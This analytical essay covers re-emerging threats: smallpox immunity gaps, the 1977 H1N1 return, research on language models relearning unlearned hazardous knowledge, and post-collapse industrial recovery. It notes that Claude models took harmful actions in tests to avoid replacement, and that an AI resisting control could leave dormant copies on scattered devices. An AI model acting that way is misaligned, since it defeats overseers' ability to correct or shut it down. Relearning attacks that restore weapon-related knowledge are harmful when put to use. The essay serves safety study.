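Immunity to smallpox has gradually declined because countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease had gone. The vaccine caused serious side effects in a few people, and there was no longer a reason to accept them. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, and other countries had followed by the early 1980s. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that most people under 45 have never had the vaccine. People born since 1980 make up roughly 70% of the world's population. Many older people were vaccinated, but their protection has waned.

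Suppose one smallpox patient would infect five others if nobody were immune, which is within the range of historical estimates. If four in five people are immune, each patient infects one other on average, and an outbreak barely keeps going. If only one in ten is immune, each patient infects 4.5 others on average, and the third round of infection produces about 90 new cases for every original one, compared with one when four in five are immune. This assumes that nobody responds to the outbreak, but it shows how the same escaped virus could do much more harm now than in 1970.

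Other defences have weakened too. Few working doctors have seen a smallpox patient, and even in 1978 doctors in Birmingham took nearly two weeks to recognise one. Vaccinators in the eradication campaign routinely pricked the skin several times with a two-pronged needle, but WHO had to publish instructions for this technique during the mpox outbreak that began in 2022. Far more people now have weak immune systems, partly because of HIV, and the older vaccines contain live virus that can make these people seriously ill.

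New defences are also hard to test while the disease is absent. Regulators approved tecovirimat for smallpox on the basis of animal experiments and safety tests in healthy people, because there were no patients to treat. In two later trials in people with mpox, the drug was safe but did not speed recovery. It might still work against smallpox, but researchers cannot test this in patients unless the disease returns.

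In 2019 WHO put the world's stockpiles of smallpox vaccine at 600 to 700 million doses, roughly one for every thirteen people alive today. In early 2024 WHO held 2.7 million doses in Switzerland, and governments had promised about 28 million more. WHO's vaccine advisers thought this might be enough, because they would vaccinate patients' contacts and health workers rather than whole populations. That approach worked in the 1970s, and smallpox is easier to contain than influenza because most patients are visibly ill by the time they spread it. But the approach depends on finding cases early and delivering doses, and PHM doubts that countries would share vaccine fairly.

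The mpox outbreaks give some grounds for that doubt. The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, and experts had predicted that related viruses might spread more once vaccination stopped. Between January 2022 and July 2026, countries reported 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). The head of Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, says those countries were "left behind" in 2022. Gavi and its partners did not launch a shared stockpile of mpox vaccine until August 2026.

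### The influenza that came back in 1977

Smallpox has not returned, but an H1N1 influenza strain came back after disappearing for twenty years. H1N1 had circulated among people until 1957, when a new type of influenza replaced it. In May 1977 it appeared in three places in north-eastern China at almost the same time. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It became known as "Russian flu" because the Soviet Union had reported it to WHO.

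The returning influenza strain mostly infected people under about 26, who were too young to have gained much immunity when it last circulated. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76%, fell ill within nine days, and the academy suspended all training. The illness was mild, however, with a death rate slightly below that of seasonal influenza. The strain kept circulating for more than thirty years.

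Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so a strain that had been infecting people or animals since 1950 should have looked quite different by 1977, but this one had hardly changed. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), found that one of its surface proteins was more than 98% identical to the same protein in strains that laboratories had collected between 1948 and 1951 in Albany, Rome and Missouri. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* infers from the few differences that the virus had left storage about a year before anyone detected it.

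A natural origin is therefore unlikely. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* defends the possibility, partly because one of the strain's genes resembles that of a 1947 virus, which suggests that two strains had mixed. But it accepts that the mixing could also have happened in a laboratory. It also argues that a laboratory responsible for the release would have admitted it by now, which seems to overestimate how willing laboratories are to admit responsibility.

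Deliberate release is also unlikely, even though the Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme and the strain hit people of military age hardest. A mild influenza that spreads everywhere is a poor weapon, and Rozo and Gronvall report that the programme mostly used influenza work as a cover for research on other diseases.

The remaining explanations are a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. Chinese and Soviet laboratories told WHO at the time that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years, and WHO ruled out an accident. But the laboratories had an obvious reason to say this. The virus's near-simultaneous appearance in three places is better evidence against a single leak than their denials, and it fits a trial involving many people.

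Other evidence also favours a trial. In early 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The United States began a national vaccination programme, and other countries started their own research. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) reports that experts meeting at WHO that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines because they had heard that several researchers planned to make them. Many samples from 1977 also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a typical result of weakening a virus for a vaccine. The most direct evidence is a remark by the Chinese virologist C. M. Chu, who told a colleague that the strain came from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1. His remark is second-hand, and nobody has published records of the trials.

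Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, put these events in order and conclude that fear of an H1N1 pandemic caused one. Their account is the most convincing, but it is unproven. Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, gave an unnatural origin 37 points out of 60 on a checklist and called this a 62% probability. That figure is a share of the available points, not a probability, and the match with the old strains alone justifies more confidence than that. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, are too confident in treating an accidental release as settled.

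Whether the cause was an accident or a trial matters a good deal in arguments about laboratory safety. Rozo and Gronvall wrote during a debate over whether to fund experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and they argued that little can be learned about such experiments from a failed vaccine trial. The distinction matters less to how a lost strain can return, because on either account someone had kept the virus frozen for more than twenty years and someone took it out, probably to protect people from a related virus.

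H2N2, the type of influenza that replaced H1N1 in 1957, has not circulated in people since 1968, and nobody born since then has caught it. In 2005 health officials discovered that laboratories in 18 countries had received it by mistake in routine test kits. They told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no known infections followed.

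## Language models that relearn what was removed

Developers can train a language model until it fails questions on a dangerous subject, but a little further training often brings the answers back. The model may still contain the knowledge they tried to remove, as a latent capability that ordinary tests don't detect. The influenza strain of 1977, by contrast, could return because somebody had kept samples of it in a freezer. Researchers can study how language models regain capabilities by experiment, which nobody could do with the Mycenaeans or the Reichswehr. They can copy a model, remove a capability from the copy, retrain it and compare it with the original.

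### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

*Pretraining* adjusts a model's billions of weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the model learns facts and skills in the process. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as to make the model follow instructions. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave everything else unchanged. Developers may want to remove private details, copyrighted books or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Unlearning costs far less than pretraining a new model without the unwanted text.

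The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, changing the weights so the model predicts the unwanted text worse. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Developers usually train on ordinary text at the same time to limit damage to other abilities.

Lasting removal matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests, but anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it at will. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that there is no way to withdraw all the copies once the weights are public.

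### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them but no longer produce them. Retraining it on the same facts can't show which, because the retraining may teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore made a model unlearn two sets of unrelated facts, retrained it on the first set only, and tested it on the second. One of their datasets consisted of twentieth-century events and their dates. Nobody can work out when the World Health Organization began from the year the *Titanic* sank, so if the answers to the second set return, they were probably in the weights all along.

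The share of the lost knowledge that came back is

(after − unlearned) / (original − unlearned),

where "after" is the score on the second set after retraining, "unlearned" is the score just before retraining, and "original" is the score before unlearning. Suppose a model scores 70% originally, 30% after unlearning and 66% after retraining. It lost 40 points and regained 36, so 90% came back.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. They calculated this by dividing the retrained score by the score the original model gets after the same retraining. In the example, if retraining leaves the original model at 70%, their measure gives 94%, and a model that recovered nothing would still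 get 43%. The 88% is therefore not the share of lost knowledge that returned, though scores did come back close to their original levels.

Stronger unlearning did not stop the model from relearning. In one test on the dates, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning so strongly that the model's accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of what they had tried to remove.

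The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was in the model. They taught a model some made-up birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%, recovering about 76% of the lost accuracy.

In the main experiment, where Deeb and Roger let unlearning change the whole model, two of the three methods mostly kept made-up birthdays from returning. The first version of their paper reported the opposite. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a reviewer's comments led them to discover that the data gave some names two different birthdays, and correcting this reversed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning, which they used to add the birthdays, makes fairly superficial changes that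 are easy to undo. If so, researchers who insert facts into a model and then remove them will overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

The test cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because a removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on other facts would not reach it. It also works only for knowledge that can be split into two sets of facts, where learning one set reveals nothing about the other. Programming, for example, can't be split this way.

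### Harmless training that brings knowledge back

Knowledge can return even if nobody is trying to recover it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors and then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set was about the same ten authors but did not ask for their names. The second asked for the names of different authors, in much the same wording as the unlearned questions. They counted a name as recovered only when the model produced a forgotten author's full name exactly.

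After 50 steps of gradient ascent, extensive fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors did not bring back any names, but a few updates on the similarly worded questions about other authors did. The proposed explanation is that every answer puts the name after a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this repeated phrase more than the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrase, and the forgotten names came back with it.

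This explanation suggested paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning them. With varied wording, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set of material for the same number of steps, on-topic material lost most of its advantage in bringing knowledge back. Earlier researchers had credited the shared topic, but the on-topic material in their experiments had often received more training. For Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter. This is good evidence against the topic explanation but weaker evidence that sentence structure is the cause, since all the Harry Potter sets were about equally similar in wording to the forgotten questions. The birthdays in Deeb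 and Roger's study also followed a fixed pattern, and with two methods they mostly stayed forgotten, so sentence structure is probably only part of the cause.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to make language models forget everything except one field, such as medicine. In their smallest Llama model, this cut the share of disguised harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from just over half to almost zero. But after they fine-tuned a model on 400 ordinary instructions, about 40% of attacks succeeded. They concluded that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune later.

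The 40% is the rate of answers that another model judged unsafe. It depends on how readily the tested model complies with a request as well as on what it can do. Fine-tuning on medical examples alone, with no unlearning, had also made the original models more likely to answer harmful questions. The result is good evidence that the protection is fragile, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge survived.

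### Why unlearning reverses, and methods that resist it

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. These lists vary mostly along a few directions, which statisticians call principal components. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined what these directions represent in biology texts. The broadest responded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", and even to "the", while narrow ones responded to details such as a particular virus strain.

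Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the broad directions, which all kinds of text depend on, so it damages other abilities. It is also easy to reverse, because retraining on related text changes the same directions back. In the weight changes that Sondej and colleagues analysed, the fifty broadest directions accounted for 33% to 41% of the change from ordinary methods, 34% of the change from retraining, and about 6% of the change from their own method.

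Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a formula for this. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

1 − *e*^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² measures how much texts vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along a broad direction, it reverses only about 11% along one with a twentieth of the variance.

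Their method therefore ignores the broad directions during unlearning, and they combined it with an earlier technique that filters the weight changes in a similar way. They used Deeb and Roger's test but reported the number of points regained, which makes methods that removed less knowledge look better. The table converts their scores into the share of lost knowledge that came back. The questions are multiple-choice, so guessing would score about 25%.

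| Subject | Original score | Basic method: unlearned, then retrained | Share back | Combined method: unlearned, then retrained | Share back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 94% | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 85% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 9% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 27.0%, then 51.5% | 59% | 25.9%, then 30.9% | 12% |

The combined method hardly affected general knowledge, with scores on a broad exam falling from 65.1% to 63.8% at worst. Most of the gain came from the earlier technique, which alone cut the shares to 45%, 18% and 19%. The new method alone achieved much less. Deeb and Roger put the margin of error in their tests at up to 5.5 points, so the smallest recoveries in the table could be noise.

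Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions are ignored. On cybersecurity, ignoring the broadest directions left the model at 31.6% after retraining, compared with about 37% for middling or random ones. The difference supports their explanation but is modest.

Sondej and colleagues tested their method on three models, trying to remove both knowledge, such as facts about real people, and habits, such as flattering the user. After retraining, they measured how far the probability of the targeted answer remained below its original level. The drop was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with five common ones. They stopped each method once it had disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by a small fixed amount. On biology, the common methods had achieved little unlearning by then, so the large multiples partly reflect those methods' side effects.

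Two other studies help explain why some changes last longer than others. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes the idea that moving the weights further from their original values is enough to make a removal last. A random change can move them a long way and ruin the model without removing the target capability in any useful sense. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of its rules. The rules took more steps to return after longer fine-tuning. Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone, however. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than a new network needed to learn them, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

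Other papers report more durable removal. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that unlearned knowledge did not resurface after more training on the text its method was designed to preserve, though this is an easier test than deliberate retraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models built from the start with components that developers can switch off to remove knowledge. With the Harry Potter component off, a model relearned the material at nearly the same pace as one that had never seen it. That is about as good as unlearning can get, although anyone releasing such a model would presumably have to delete the component, not just switch it off.

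These results are evidence that unlearning can work. Deeb and Roger's 88% figure came from three methods tested in 2024, and newer methods let much less return. But new methods still have to be tested by retraining the model, since success on ordinary tests is a poor guide to how much will return. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) beat the strongest rival methods by 6% to 9% on three sets of forgetting tests, but nobody had retrained the models after the unlearning.

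### Models that never saw the material

Developers can also leave the unwanted text out of pretraining. A filtered model has not learned the subject, whereas an unlearned model may still hold the knowledge without using it. Retraining can still teach the filtered model the subject, but the new data has to supply the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, removing documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. They then tested the models on a standard set of biology questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

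The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues write that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining.

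The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. Adding a second safeguard stopped the models from using supplied passages, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

Filtering looks weaker in *DETER*, where Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens. When they also interrupted pretraining with regular steps of gradient ascent on medical text, the model needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. That is still about a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

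The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. Predicting the text of a medical paper depends partly on its style and on general biology, so a model can probably catch up on that measure before it learns many specific facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, and more of it may have remained in the training text after filtering.

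Relearning also depends on how developers filter the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU in models of 1.8 billion weights. Overcoming a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, but overcoming one that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. The advantage of filtering grew with model size.

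Even perfect filtering would not determine how fast a model can learn the missing subject, because two models that behave identically and contain the same information can still differ in how easily they can be retrained. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows this by rescaling some of a model's weights without changing its outputs. After the same amount of retraining, the rescaled version reached 69% accuracy on the training task, while the original reached 59%.

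### Stored copies of a shut-down AI

A whole model could also return after a shutdown if somebody had kept its weights. This hypothetical case is more like reviving a frozen virus than recovering an unlearned capability, because an intact copy of the weights contains everything the model had learned and, unlike a person's skill, doesn't fade with time.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how governments might respond if AI systems were operating outside anyone's control and regaining control was extremely costly. It distinguishes containment, which stops the systems from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A contained system might still exist, so if people restored networks and computing before neutralising it, they would face the same loss of control again.

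Neutralising AI systems might be simple if people had lost control of them by accident, for instance because many systems had begun competing for resources faster than people could intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other could then be enough. It would be much harder if a system was deliberately resisting, because it might have left dormant copies on scattered devices. Finding most of the copies would not be enough, as with hidden stores of equipment in an arms programme.

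A stored copy can do nothing until a person or another program runs it. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. A phone or laptop could perhaps store part of a large model, but running the whole model quickly takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Defenders might therefore find it easier to control the computers that could run a copy than to find every file. But cutting off power or networks could do great harm, so Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for such shutdowns.

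In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have interests that matter morally. It also hoped that making retirement less final would make models less likely to take harmful actions to avoid being replaced, as Claude models had done in some tests.

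A company can quickly bring back a model it recently retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after many of them complained. An older model might take more work, since engineers would need software that could still run it, and someone would have to pay for the computers.

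## Rebuilding industry after a global collapse

An industrial economy can't be restored from one stored file, as a retired AI model can, because it depends on millions of people doing different jobs with machines that other people make and repair. If a nuclear war or a pandemic ended industrial production everywhere, survivors would have to rebuild it from what was left. No society has had to do this, so estimates of how long it would take rely heavily on guesswork.

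The researcher Luisa Rodriguez made one of the few detailed estimates. She concluded that industry would very likely return, perhaps within a century or so and at worst after about 33,000 years. She wrote the estimate in 2019 and 2020 and posted it more than two years later, still as a rough draft, warning that parts were probably quite wrong.

### What survivors would inherit

Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, failing at once for more than six months. In a companion article, she argues that people would probably survive this, because extinction would require every scattered group to die out. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only about 1 in 3,000. A threat that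 hit every group, such as years of cold after a nuclear war, would raise the risk. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Survivors would first live on what the dead left behind. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview, gives rough figures for this "grace period". Existing food stocks would last at most a couple of weeks if half the world's people died, but years if 99% did.

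The draft then considers a case where nobody restores industry within a lifetime and the survivors' descendants go back to hunting and gathering. It draws on *The Knowledge* (2014) by Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's work. The book explains how people could rebuild basic technologies. For example, wood heated in a sealed metal container gives off vapours that condense into tar and a liquid containing methanol, acetone and acetic acid. A simple generator needs little more than a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire.

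People have improvised electrical equipment in emergencies. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators from car alternators, and prisoners in the Second World War built radios using rusty razor blades and pencil graphite. But these people had factory-made parts and had grown up with electricity. People born a century after a collapse might have such parts but be unfamiliar with electricity.

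Old equipment could still save survivors a great deal of time. To cut accurate metal screws, a machinist needs a lathe that already contains an accurate screw, and the first precise screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Someone who finds a good screw in a scrapyard can use it to make many more. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal for a long time before they had to smelt ore.

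Some materials would be harder to get than they were the first time. Survivors would need sulphur to make sulphuric acid, which is used to produce fertiliser and much else. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. Natural rubber grows only in the tropics, so most survivors could get it only through long-distance trade.

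### How the estimate works

Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable. After the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago, several regions began farming independently within about 5,000 years of one another. Industry followed roughly 10,000 years after farming, and she uses this as her best guess for the average gap between the two if history ran again.

She treats the wait as random, with the same chance of industry starting in every year. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that industry has started by year *t* is

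1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

If the average wait for industry to return is 10,000 years, there is a 90% chance that the wait will last between about 500 and 30,000 years. The pessimistic version of the estimate assumes that industry came unusually early in our history, with only a 10% chance of coming so soon. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

She next guesses how much faster or slower things would go after a collapse than they did the first time.

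| What would change the speed | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 times | 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 times | 1 time |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 times | 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

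All of these multipliers are guesses. The largest and vaguest is Rodriguez's estimate that recovery would be five to ten times faster because property rights, honest government and the scientific method would partly survive. She calls this very speculative. Without that multiplier, the range falls to between 0.5 and 9 times, so a second industrial revolution could take longer than the first. The ranges in years also leave out luck. If the average wait were 33,000 years, her formula would give a 5% chance of waiting about 99,000 years or more.

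The last step is to estimate the chance that humans would still exist when industry returned. The genus *Homo*'s long survival suggests that its yearly risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000. At exactly that risk, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/870,000), which is 99.99% for 100 years and 96% for 33,000 years. Rodriguez gives the second figure as 97%, which fits 30,000 years.

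The choice of risk affects the result more than the rounding does. *Homo sapiens* has a shorter record, from which we can infer only that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At that risk, the chance of lasting 33,000 years would be 9%. (Rodriguez's table has 32%, which does not fit the formula.) Both risks are upper limits, so the true chance is probably higher than either calculated figure.

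A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes recovery would eventually happen and estimates only the chance that people would survive until then. If there were a 20% chance of some permanent barrier, such as a lack of usable fuel, the 96% would fall to 77%. Even if all the inputs were right, 97% to 99.99% would therefore be the chance of avoiding natural extinction while waiting for recovery, not the chance of recovery.

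Rodriguez has since become less hopeful. In the 2021 interview, her best guess was that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. When she posted the draft, she wrote that permanent stagnation seemed somewhat more likely to her than when she was working on it, mainly because of climate change.

The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His view adds less support than an independent one would, because he advised Rodriguez on her project and Dartnell supervised it. Still, Rodriguez lists Dartnell among those who think that the death of half the world's people, or even fewer, would probably bring civilisation down, a claim she doubts.

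### Whether industry would start a second time

*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses an argument by the researcher Karim Jebari. Many societies developed farming independently, but industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual preconditions but did not industrialise. Jebari infers that industry may depend on a good deal of luck, and that survivors could regain farming but never industry.

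MichaelA argues that industry spread too fast for anyone else to develop it independently. Farming societies could go thousands of years without influencing one another, while British machines reached other countries within decades. This is a good answer to the argument that industry is unlikely to develop again because it arose independently only once, but it doesn't show how likely a second industrialization would be.

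Historians disagree about how much industrialisation depended on conditions particular to Britain. Some think the Roman Empire or Song China could have industrialised. Under the Song dynasty, from the tenth century, Chinese workshops had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled when the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention. If they are right, survivors could have all the necessary manuals and still have little reason to build machines if labour was cheap. Similarly, Greeks in the tenth century BC could have learned writing from their neighbours but may not have done so because they apparently had little use for it.

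David Manheim, in a reply to MichaelA, argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress was possible. Survivors would know that people had once flown and talked across oceans. This knowledge would help them choose what to work on and avoid some dead ends, but it would not necessarily make the work fast. The countries that built atomic bombs after the United States knew it could be done, and all of them took longer.

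Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought she was too pessimistic. One estimated that survivors would need about a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another century to copy the machines lying around them. A second reader suggested that poor countries that caught up with rich ones are a better guide to recovery than the original course of history. Japan, for example, opened its first railway in 1872 and was a major industrial power within about fifty years. But Japan bought foreign machines and hired foreign engineers, so the comparison works only if some region keeps its industry, in which case the collapse was not fully global.

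It is quite possible that a working industrial region would survive, since a disaster would not affect all places equally. The interview mentions New Zealand and Tasmania as places that might escape the worst of a nuclear winter. It also describes how Hiroshima and Nagasaki quickly restored some services after the atomic bombs, with trains running on about the second day. Both cities could get help from the rest of Japan. A surviving industrial region could help others in the same way, and its survival might matter more than any of the multipliers in Rodriguez's table.

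### Fuel and climate

Industrial Britain ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of the world's easily reached coal is now gone. Rodriguez replies that plenty remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. The mine shows that accessible coal still exists, but its output depends on enormous machines and railways. Most survivors would not live near Wyoming, so many might not be able to get this coal.

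Wood could replace some of the coal. By a common rule of thumb, an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing Britain's 50 million tons in 1850 would have taken some 50 million acres, and Great Britain covers only about 57 million. Turning the wood into charcoal, which burns hot enough to smelt iron, would lose some of the heat. But Brazilian firms make iron with charcoal today, and a smaller population would need less fuel. Water and wind could also supply electricity. Dartnell nevertheless concluded in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that industrialising without coal would be very difficult. MacAskill wants to leave easily reached coal in the ground, partly so that survivors could use it.

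One of Rodriguez's readers argued that expensive fuel could stop recovery altogether. If the economy grew no faster than the population, people would never get richer on average, and few could leave farming for other work. A society could plausibly get stuck this way for a very long time. It is less clear that this would last forever, since a useful invention or a fall in population could raise incomes for a while. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery and perhaps a few, but she is much less confident about many.

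Lasting climate change worries her most. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. Her evidence about farming strengthens this concern. If people took up farming only once the climate had become mild and stable, they might not be able to return to it in a climate that is neither. Survivors would have some advantages, including crops improved by thousands of years of breeding, and they could move towards the poles. Whether that would be enough depends on how severe the warming was, which she does not estimate.

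### Populations that may not regrow

Rodriguez expects the population to recover quickly. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she says that after a 90% loss it would return to today's level in about 100 years if it grew at 2.2% a year, the fastest rate ever recorded, or in about 240 years at the rate of early farmers. The 240-year estimate implies growth of almost 1% a year. Farming populations have sometimes grown that fast on empty land, but the world's population grew on average by well under 0.1% a year between the beginnings of farming and the industrial revolution. Even at 0.1%, recovery would take about 2,300 years.

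Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether the population would recover at all. They compare three models of how people decide how many children to have.

In the first, which they call Malthusian after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. When many people die, each survivor has more land and a higher income, and so can afford more children. The population then grows back to its old size, where scarce land limits it again.

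In the second, social norms determine family size. If parents typically have just enough children to replace themselves, they go on doing so after a disaster. A population that has lost half its members then stays at half its former size until the norms change.

The third, the Barro-Becker model, is a standard economic model of modern families. A shortage of workers raises wages, so people can afford more children, but they also lose more pay when they take time off to raise them. With the parameter values Alexandrie and Eden chose, the lost pay has the greater effect after a large disaster. If a disaster kills more than about 13% of people, the long-run population falls by an even larger share. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing strong conclusions from these values.

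In the Barro-Becker model, a disaster that destroys people and equipment in equal proportion, as a nuclear war might, causes a permanent loss. Each survivor has as much equipment as before and wages stay the same, so parents have no reason to change the size of their families.

After a collapse severe enough to end industry, the Malthusian model seems to fit best of the three, because most people would be farming with simple tools, and food and land would limit how many children survived. The Barro-Becker model, by contrast, describes people who weigh children against wages in a working modern economy. Even in the Malthusian model, the population would recover only to the number the land could support with the methods people had. Before the industrial revolution, that number was under a billion, compared with about eight billion today.

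*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) describes low birth rates as a threat that requires no disaster. Two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children on average to replace their generation. If the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66 children per woman, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445. Women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children in 27 countries with good records, and it has not risen above two again in any of them.

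They argue that a small population would find it harder to sustain a complex economy. People could specialise less, so there might not be enough experts to make, say, a new vaccine. Fewer people would also have fewer new ideas, and a good idea can benefit everyone, however many people there are. Some costs, such as that of deflecting an asteroid, are the same for any population. If incomes per person were equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million.

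These arguments apply directly to survivors trying to rebuild, but the evidence on birth rates doesn't. It comes from countries with contraception, schools and low child mortality, and a collapse could remove all three. Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows why birth rates have fallen. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a reply to their later book on the subject, Karpf complains that they dismiss the possibility that later generations will want something different.

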